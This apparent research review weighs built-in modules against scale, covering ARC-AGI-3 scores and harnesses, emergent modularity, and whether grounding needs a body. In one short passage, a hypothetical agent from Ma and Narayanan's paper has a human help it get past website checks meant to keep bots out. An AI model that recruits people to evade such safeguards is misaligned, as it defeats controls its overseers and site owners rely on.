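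But networks that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition separately for each pair. After the researchers removed all the weights needed for the first sum, the networks still got the second right 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of network. This duplication could help explain why monolithic networks need so much data, because they learn each copy of a skill from only some of the relevant examples. But these networks were very small, and large language models may not duplicate skills in the same way.

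Designers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what each module does. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained image classifiers on pictures that each had one kind of damage, such as blur, noise or a rotation, and tested them on 160 combinations of damage. A network with a separate module for undoing each kind consistently beat the monolithic networks. But the researchers knew how they had damaged each test picture, and they used this to choose the right modules. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to work out for itself which modules it needed.

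### Two controllers with 69,900 parameters each

A modular system can also do better simply because it is larger. Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Communication in modular robotic motor control* by comparing two controllers with 69,900 parameters each. The controllers moved a pair of simulated arms with 12 muscles, and had to reach for a target with one hand or hold the hand still while a force pushed it. One controller was a single recurrent network, which carries information from each moment to the next. The other was two smaller recurrent networks working side by side.

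Li and colleagues tested both controllers under 16 combinations of muscle noise and energy cost, with ten training runs for each. The modular controller succeeded 87.59% of the time, compared with 68.91% for the monolithic one. Both did well without muscle noise, but at intermediate noise levels the monolithic controller's success rate fell to 38–53%. It recovered at the highest level, apparently because it had learned to use its muscles very little. Weaker commands produced less noise in this simulator. The recovery was fragile, though, when the researchers pushed the hand harder.

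Another test supports the idea that modules should have only a narrow connection. When Li and colleagues let the two modules exchange signals instantly, the controller did worse than with no communication. It did best when the signals were delayed by 50 to 200 milliseconds.

Of all the module experiments, this one is the closest to a matched comparison, but it doesn't show what would happen in larger systems. A large language model can have more than a million times as many parameters as these controllers, and a result at one size is compatible with every column of the table. Neither module was assigned a function, and both received the same sensory information and could command every muscle. The experiment therefore supports dividing up a controller, but it doesn't show that a robot needs a separate planner or memory.

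### Built-in symmetry at several sizes

The best measurements of how the advantage of built-in structure changes with model size come from studies of symmetry. If a molecule rotates, for example, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An *equivariant* network has this rule built in, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. Symmetry is an inductive bias, not a module, but it is a good test of built-in structure because physicists know the rule is exactly true.

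Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict the movements of colliding objects, using between 10^16 and 10^19 operations. At every budget, the equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the standard one. The fitted exponents for how error falls with computation were 0.236 for the equivariant transformer and 0.268 for the standard one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The advantage therefore looks constant, and it looks large because halving the error with an exponent of 0.268 takes about 13 times as much computation. The advantage in training time may be smaller, because the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently.

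These measurements don't rule out the advantage disappearing as models grow. The standard transformer's fitted curve is slightly steeper, and if both curves continued unchanged, they would meet at around 10^27 operations. This extrapolation is unreliable because the experiments stopped at 10^19, but the range matters in practice because the largest language models of 2024 already used about 10^25.

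Brehmer and colleagues also found that a standard transformer could learn from as little data as the equivariant one if they added rotated and shifted copies of the training examples and trained it for long enough. Designers who know a symmetry can therefore build it into the training data instead of the network.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found steeper curves for networks with more built-in symmetry. The study trained four types of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The exponent rose from 0.142 for the network with no built-in symmetry to 0.173, 0.255 and 0.403 for the one that represented symmetry in the most detail. At these rates, halving the error would take the first network about 130 times as much computation and the last one less than six times as much. The more symmetric networks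 also had steeper curves when the study measured training time instead of arithmetic operations.

Here, teaching the symmetry through training did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalised the unconstrained network for breaking the symmetry, but its scaling exponent for computation did not change. When they trained this network repeatedly on a small dataset with rotated copies of its examples, the equivariant network's lead still grew as computation increased.

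The two studies used different tasks, but their choice of general network may matter just as much. Brehmer and colleagues compared their equivariant network with a transformer, the most successful general design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh couldn't train ordinary transformers reliably on their task, so they used a basic network in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours. This network got worse when they added layers, so its slow improvement may come partly from a weak design. The four network types also differed in more than symmetry, although giving the best type more detailed geometric features did improve its exponent.

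Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore show that built-in structure can make the curve steeper, but not that the curve would be steeper than that of the strongest general network. General networks can learn symmetries too. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that an image model's size, data and training method can matter more than its architecture for how well it learns a symmetry. A trained transformer can even respect a symmetry better than a convolutional network.

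### Whether language models have replaced specialised ones

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, computer code, knowledge graphs, point clouds and proteins. It found that large language models had not generally replaced specialised models. If built-in structure soon stopped mattering, they should have done so by now for many kinds of data. Language models were competitive when there were very few examples, when the task used discrete symbols, or when a knowledge graph came with written descriptions.

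Elsewhere, apparent successes often had another explanation. In one study in the review, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The systems then predicted as well as before or better, and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. In another, Fatemi and colleagues changed only how they described a graph in words, and a model's accuracy shifted by about 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. If the model had captured the graph's structure, its accuracy shouldn't have depended so much on the wording.

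Rezaee also found that researchers in separate fields had started with language-like models and later put specialised structure back in. Some protein models now receive information about the protein's three-dimensional shape, and chemists gave language models extra tools after the models failed to track rings and branches in molecules. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated".

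This is good evidence that tools and specialised encoders still help language models. It is weaker evidence against scale in general, because a general network could learn directly from proteins or measurements instead of from descriptions of them. TabPFN, one of the strongest models for tables, gets its inductive bias mainly from training on a huge number of artificial tasks, which is what a defender of scale would recommend. The review also covers a decade of papers, screened by a single person, and doesn't measure how the gap changes with model size. Rezaee does propose a controlled experiment to measure the gap.

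### New combinations without built-in modules

Early results on compositional generalisation favoured the defenders of modules. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to turn questions about films into database queries. Error rates were about ten times higher when the test questions combined grammatical rules in moderately different ways from the training questions, even with nearly 900,000 training examples. However, more data kept helping, and the researchers never increased the size of the model.

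*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2022) on similar tasks. Among models given further training on the task, larger ones did no better than smaller ones, or even did worse. Size did help when models learned from examples in their instructions, but smaller models with further training still beat the larger ones.

More recent experiments give the scale explanation more support. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built families of tasks by combining a few components from a larger set. They trained standard monolithic networks on some of the combinations and tested them on others. The networks did better on new combinations when they were larger and when they had trained on more combinations. The number of training combinations they needed grew more slowly than the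 number of possible combinations.

In one experiment, each task combined three of 16 components. The networks' answers accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct answers for new combinations, whether the networks received the task description as a sentence, a set of worked examples or a scrambled code.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a standard network can handle every combination with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of components, whereas memorising each combination would take exponentially many. For this family of tasks, the proof supports *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that a general method eventually becomes simpler than a table of answers. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, but in these experiments training did find networks that generalised.

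Every component had to appear somewhere in training, and each group of components had to appear at least sometimes with components outside it. The networks also had an unlimited supply of fresh examples and were not compared with modular networks. The experiments therefore show that a network can combine familiar parts without built-in modules, but not how many fewer examples a network with such modules would have needed. Boopathy and colleagues' theory is about that difference, so the two results are compatible.

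### Variety or quantity

"More data" can mean more examples of the same things or a greater variety of things. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tests the two separately. Suppose pictures can show ten shapes in ten colours, and each shape and each colour appears in only two combinations during training. The network then sees 20 of the 100 combinations and has to recognise the shape and colour in the other 80.

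Networks improved when the researchers added more shapes and colours or showed more of the combinations, but not when they added more pictures of the same 20 combinations. With enough variety, a network came to represent a red square roughly as the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part. Uselis and colleagues proved that once a network represents pictures this way, two combinations for each shape and colour are enough for it to recognise all the rest. They also tested existing large image models, including CLIP and DINO, which did better than chance but still made mistakes.

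A robot study suggests that variety also matters for physical skill, although its evidence is less clear. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to follow commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it learned 60 of the 180 possible commands and then succeeded at 85.1% of the others. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it learned 16 commands and succeeded at 29% of new ones. The drop may be partly due to learning fewer commands, rather than to the smaller vocabulary alone.

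Variety fits the scaling explanation if scale includes broader data, as its careful defenders say, but it is a problem for the simpler belief that a larger collection will eventually cover everything. Uselis and colleagues point out that many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple, are rare or missing even in a collection of 400 million captioned images. Deliberately adding the missing combinations could take fewer resources than collecting another 400 million images, and it would not require changing the network.

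### Modules that nobody designed

Monolithic networks that learn to combine familiar parts may have developed something like modules during training. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, the networks that succeeded contained a separate trace of each component of the task, which a simple linear calculation could read out. This is a sign of emergent modularity, but it doesn't show that separate parts of the network do separate jobs.

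Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, used a stricter test from brain research called a double dissociation. Damage to one part must impair one ability but spare another, and damage to a different part must do the reverse. In some networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, removing individual neurons did not produce this pattern, because most neurons contributed to several tasks.

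The researchers then looked for combinations of neurons instead. If one task depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another on the difference, both neurons take part in both tasks, but the tasks can still be separated. On a measure of how cleanly damage separated two of the tasks, single neurons scored zero and the best combinations scored 0.47. They also separated syntax from meaning in language models, but in that test they checked which sentences the models represented as similar, not which abilities failed after damage.

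Saha and colleagues show that researchers can miss emergent modularity if they look only at single neurons. But the parts they found may not be modules in LeCun's sense, because separable functions can still exchange any amount of information. The study also does not establish how much data such parts need to form.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. With ordinary training, the networks mixed the inputs and separated them again later. But when each neuron was noisier the more active it was, the networks developed four separate channels. A penalty for combining high activity with strong outgoing connections had a similar effect without noise.

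However, the separate channels emerged only with enough training data, and the amount needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. Networks that started with separate channels generalised better and learned new tasks from fewer examples. These findings don't contradict those of Redhardt and colleagues, who measured whether networks gave the right answers, not whether their wiring was modular.

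Emergent modularity therefore supports the scaling explanation's claim that designers don't have to specify the parts. But it doesn't show that a network can find the parts with little training, and Qian and colleagues' result suggests that it sometimes can't. The amount of training may not matter in mathematics, where models can generate millions of checkable examples. It matters much more for a robot that has to learn a new chore in a few attempts, unless earlier training has already produced parts it can reuse. For such a robot, the argument for built-in modules is still stronger, provided its designers can work out which ones it needs.

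## What the ARC-AGI puzzles show about models and the software around them

Experiments on modules mostly use tiny networks, so they can't show how built-in modules would affect the models people use. The ARC-AGI benchmarks provide some evidence about large models, because researchers have tested the same model on them with different software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, runs these tests to measure how well people and machines learn something new from very little information.

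### Puzzles and games

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape takes the colour of the smallest shape it touches. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. A puzzle takes people about five minutes on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

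ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, notice that it stops at one colour but passes through another, and gradually guess where it has to go. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the games require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals.

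The foundation has published 25 games and keeps another 110 private. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its report that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that someone finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the agent finishes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, then

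level score = (h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 has an efficiency of 20/40 = 0.5 and scores 0.5², or 25%. With 100 actions it would score 4%, and at that point the foundation stops the run. Only moves in the game count, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus that can make up for a weaker level, but no game's total can exceed 100%.

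Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five but needs 58% more actions than people also scores about 40%. An agent that fails to work out the harder rules can therefore get the same score as one that works everything out slowly.

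A perfect score is also well above ordinary human performance. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When the games came out, the best model scored 0.5%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results* page and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December standard-harness scores come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's results (Faisal, 2026).

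| Reported in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

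ARC Prize lists the 97.7% score for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it must come from the second kind of harness, since the model's standard score is 81.2%.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the AI company's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also found that this model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

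These scores are the best evidence so far that the gap between AI and humans in learning from little practice has narrowed. We can't learn much from them about open-ended work, because every game has a fixed winning condition that the player has to discover but a computer can check. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### How much of the rise came from the model

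In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the oldest messages disappeared too.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning, and it summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called *compaction*. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product on games that anyone can study, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra on private games.

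The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use a minimal harness when comparing different companies' models. But preserved reasoning seems fairer when comparing models with people, because human testers don't forget why they made their last move.

The standard scores of 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September may not be fully comparable, because ARC Prize may have changed its harness in between. In the spring, ARC Prize already told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, which resembles the note-keeping in its September description. But in July, old notes could drop out of a long record, whereas in the September description models keep notes "throughout the environment". It is unclear from ARC Prize's published descriptions whether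 the harness changed or only the wording did.

Even if the harness did change, it probably explains only a small part of the rise. OpenAI's two settings together roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%. With their reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra 99.9%, though on different games, since the lower score comes from the public set. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes that set as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes it as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public set, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

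Defenders of scale can therefore point to a very large improvement between models. But as with the Remote Labor Index, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

The results for different amounts of reasoning are more informative, because the model stays the same. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Reasoning time is a form of scale, so the scaling explanation can account for those 24 points. But with preserved reasoning, the model scored 98.4% at medium effort, and the run cost about $19,300 instead of $26,100. This suggests that thinking harder about each move only partly made up for forgetting.

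### Whether preserved reasoning is a module

Preserved reasoning is not much like a module, because the same network writes the reasoning and rereads it. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the July harness removed something they normally have. The higher scores show that an agent needs a memory, but not that the memory has to be a separate part. Compaction is a little closer to a module, because only a summary passes from the early part of a game to the later part.

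A harness called Schema is a much better example. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe how it makes a model work like a physicist. The model first decides which coloured cells form objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change the objects, and tests the program against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. It uses the program to plan its moves. This is close to the world model and planner in LeCun's proposal, except that the world model is readable code instead of a trained network.

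GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games show how much the surrounding software can matter:

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness in July | 13.3% |
| The same, with preserved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Defenders of modules predict that adding a memory and a planner will help an unchanged model learn a new game, and that apparently happened here. A second version of Schema, using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, scored 98.98%. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that failed to improve at the board game Earthborne Rangers with only a file of notes.

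This is not a matched comparison, though. Schema reran every game on which it had scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better score. Its designers could also study the public games beforehand, as could the designers of Nvidia's AVO, which scored 100% on those games. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Strands Agents' own harness with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% with ARC Prize's harness.

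The foundation has a good reason to distrust such scores. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the score was 0% with or without it. This was an early harness, but the results show that a design can solve one game almost completely without helping at all in another.

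The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will become part of the models themselves. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and companies later trained their models to do it. Something similar may have happened with Schema's method. ARC Prize noticed that, without software forcing it to write a program, GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

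These games support the scale explanation better than the modules one, because GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on private games with little more than a good memory. Schema's advantage lasted only until the next generation of models. A defender of modules can point out that the best model ended up building an explicit world model, as LeCun would recommend, though no engineer had to design it. But each of these games has exact rules that fit in a short program. Nobody can write a program like that for a kitchen, so the result may not carry over to household robots.

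### What the competition winners built

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, as Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) report. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

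Part of this rise must come from better general models. NVIDIA's winning team in 2025 fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters. By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% without agent software in ARC Prize's own tests. A competitor in 2026 could therefore start from a model that already beat the previous year's winner, provided that model would run on the permitted hardware.

The software around the model mattered too, but it is hard to say which part. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes entries whose public leaderboard scores were 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games. They used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. In the games, each agent tested its guesses about the rules with short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. Nobody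 trained the model on the test games. Frieder concludes that the performance came from many choices in design and training, not from any single component.

These files did roughly what the notes failed to do in Earthborne Rangers. The models and games were different, so we can't be sure why. One plausible reason is that Frieder's agents had a procedure for testing a guess before relying on it, while the board-game players only had a place to write notes.

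Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Its earlier entry, "The Duck", won a mid-year prize. ARC Prize describes The Duck as a small open model that writes and runs Python code, treating each game as a programming problem. Another entry for that prize got its best result in a run with its extra components switched off. The best paper award went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. Karten's *Continual Harness* goes further by having the agent write its own reusable skills and improve its own instructions.

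These designs add general-purpose parts: a way to run code, a place to keep files and a searchable history. They contain little knowledge of the games. That is a reasonable compromise between the modular and scaling explanations. It is also close to what Sutton recommends, since the parts help the agent search and learn but leave it to discover the rules itself.

### Puzzles without pretraining

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 might not show that a model can learn from a few examples. The foundation suspects that AI companies, deliberately or not, have trained their models on many similar puzzles, which models can generate by the million as synthetic data. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark. Success after practice on millions of puzzles is weak evidence of sample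 efficiency, though defenders of scale may not mind, since they expect broad practice to produce new abilities. Companies could also train on imitations of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Small networks trained from scratch avoid much of this problem, because they aren't trained on internet text. In 2025, ARC Prize gave its top paper award to Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another small system, CompressARC, scored about 4% with no training before it was given the puzzle. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, the easier first version of the benchmark, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

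By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters had reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. The NVIDIA model that won in 2025 was about 50 times larger and scored 24.03%. This counts against the view that only scale matters. It mainly supports well-chosen inductive biases and training methods rather than specialised modules, because a small network isn't necessarily divided into modules. Many of the best systems in 2025 relied on repeatedly improving their attempt at a single puzzle, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call a refinement loop in *ARC Prize 2025*.

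*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system without neural networks that searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps the better ones, and hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. When Case and Danger combined it with NVIDIA's 2025 winner, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

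The two programs together did better than either alone, which supports neuro-symbolic systems. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot's main advantage is its very low cost, and it scores far below GPT-6.2, a general model that scored 95.8%. For these puzzles, built-in rules can save a lot of computation and data, but a high score doesn't require them.

### Acting without a body

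The ARC-AGI-3 games give the embodied view some support because they suggest that collecting evidence and interpreting it are different skills. On ARC Prize's results page, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Both models were fairly good at finding a rule from examples they were given, but very poor when they had to produce the examples by acting. Limited memory may explain part of the difference, since a long game requires more of it than a single puzzle.

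But acting in these games hardly involves a body. The player has no limbs and feels no weight, so an agent could master every game without learning physical skills such as how hard to grip a glass. The designers made the games turn-based, so that nothing moves until the player chooses, because they wanted to test reasoning instead of perception and reflexes.

The strongest models' results also count against the claim that understanding the physical world requires a body. The games depend on ideas such as persistent objects, gravity and bouncing, and GPT-6 Astra used those ideas more efficiently than most human testers. It may have learned them from text and images, or by acting in software environments during training. If it did need to act to learn them, acting through a keyboard and a screen may have been enough.

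## What can be learned about the world without acting in it?

GPT-6 Astra must have learned from some source that objects fall and bounce. An AI system can learn about the world by reading what people have written, by watching images and video, or by acting in some environment and seeing what happens. Defenders of simulated embodiment have to show that acting teaches something that reading and watching don't, and that people's remaining advantages over AI depend on it.

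Watching alone can mislead a learner about causes. Suppose half the cups in a café are full, and the staff always carry full cups slowly and empty ones quickly. Full cups spill 10% of the time at the slow pace, and empty cups never spill. Someone who records only speeds and spills will find

P(spill | slow) = 0.10 and P(spill | fast) = 0

and may conclude that hurrying prevents spills. A learner that picks up cups at random and hurries will find that full ones spill, say, 60% of the time. Half its cups are full, so

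P(spill | do(fast)) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and P(spill | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a speed that the learner chose itself. Noticing how full each cup is would help someone watching a café only a little, because nobody there ever hurries with a full one. But a waiter could tell the watcher not to hurry with a full cup. Text likewise contains the results of many experiments that other people have done.

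| Source | What it teaches well | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Facts, purposes, and causes that other people have worked out | Whatever nobody bothers to write down |
| Images and video | Shape, layout and movement | Force, touch, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Action with feedback | The effects of the learner's own choices, including mistakes | Whatever the learner never tries |

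### Why text teaches so much

A very low-quality 30-second video call takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, uses this comparison to explain why only AI systems trained on language had become good at reasoning across many subjects. A sentence contains little besides the facts people care about, so a language model has far less to predict than a model that continues a video, which must also predict details such as shadows.

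Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. A model can approach an ordinary physical question like this using what people have written about slopes and round objects. But sentences are efficient because they leave out details, and these may include details a robot needs. For example, people write about picking up a mug but rarely mention how hard they squeezed it.

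### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept Harnad's point that symbols need a link to things outside themselves, but deny that the link requires a body. Their argument has six steps:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Motivation requires ranking some states above others. Symbols alone contain no ranking, so it has to come from grounding.
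3. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, as language models show.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. The environment can be digital.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to value states, which again comes from grounding, and a way to reach better ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go do this without bodies.
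6. Three of the four abilities therefore require grounding, and none of them requires a body.

An embodiment theorist would most likely deny the first step. Ma and Narayanan took their four abilities from five published definitions of intelligence, none of which mentions a body, so it isn't surprising that their conclusion doesn't either. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) start from a different list. They think achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories require language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. That claim looks too strong after the mathematical proofs of 2026, unless proving a famous theorem is a much lesser achievement than devising a theory.

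The fourth step can also be disputed, because an agent that learns causes by editing files learns how files behave, and this may teach it nothing about mugs. Ma and Narayanan largely accept this. They reply that physical intuition isn't necessary for intelligence, and that a system could in theory acquire it from images and sound. But they admit that this would be extremely inefficient, and that a body "may be the only tractable way" to acquire it. This admission matters more than their conclusion for explaining why robots struggle with housework.

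Their imagined agent shows the same limit. It operates on the internet, writes its own tools and earns money by selling software. It does all the thinking, but when it needs a body, it relies on a cooperative human, who follows its instructions to transfer the money and get past the checks that keep bots off websites.

The argument is also more compatible with simulated bodies than its title suggests. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world, so a robot in a simulator would count as a digital agent. And they insist that a system must act, because they think one that only read and watched could predict very well but would not understand causes.

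### How people and models rate the same words

Philosophical arguments can't show how much a reader of text misses, so several groups have compared people's concepts with those of models.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models questions about roughly 4,400 words. Thousands of people had already answered the same questions. Some were about general qualities, such as how exciting or how large a thing is. Others were about the senses (how much do you experience a flower by smelling?) or about movement (how much do you experience it with your torso?). The researchers then checked whether a model's answers matched those of individual people about as closely as people's answers matched each other.

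| Kind of question | Comparisons in which the model matched people |
|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 produced all six of the matches on senses and movement. The other models were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the questions most closely related to vision, and it also got better at rating touch. A question's relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Each company also changed much else between its two models, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of images.

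The poor match on movement has explanations other than the lack of a body. One is that people seldom mention their torsos in writing. Models may also have learned more than their ratings suggest, since in a study described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the human ratings improved the models substantially. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, add that language may already carry much sensory information, which would make it hard to tell what comes from words and what comes from the senses.

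Newer models show a similar split between what they know and what they use. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated words on 14 qualities, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimated ceiling, based on how well two groups of people would agree, was 0.87. Larger models did better, though ratings of sensory qualities remained weak.

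The result was very different when the task was free association. People mentioned feelings and inner states much more often than models, which relied on associated words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, against a ceiling above 0.9, and larger models were not reliably closer. Models that also take in images did not close the gap.

Chlapanis and colleagues suspect that more text won't close the gap either. But models that had not yet been through the later stages of training, in which companies turn a text predictor into an assistant, were somewhat closer to people. A missing body can't explain the part of the gap that later training adds. It is also unclear how much the gap matters in practice, since a model that associates "justice" with "law" instead of a feeling of anger could still do excellent legal work.

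### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are called yellow without having any idea what yellow is. People born blind know much more about colour than Locke expected. According to a 2021 report by the National Eye Institute, they understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost exactly as sighted people do, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that they even share sighted people's intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

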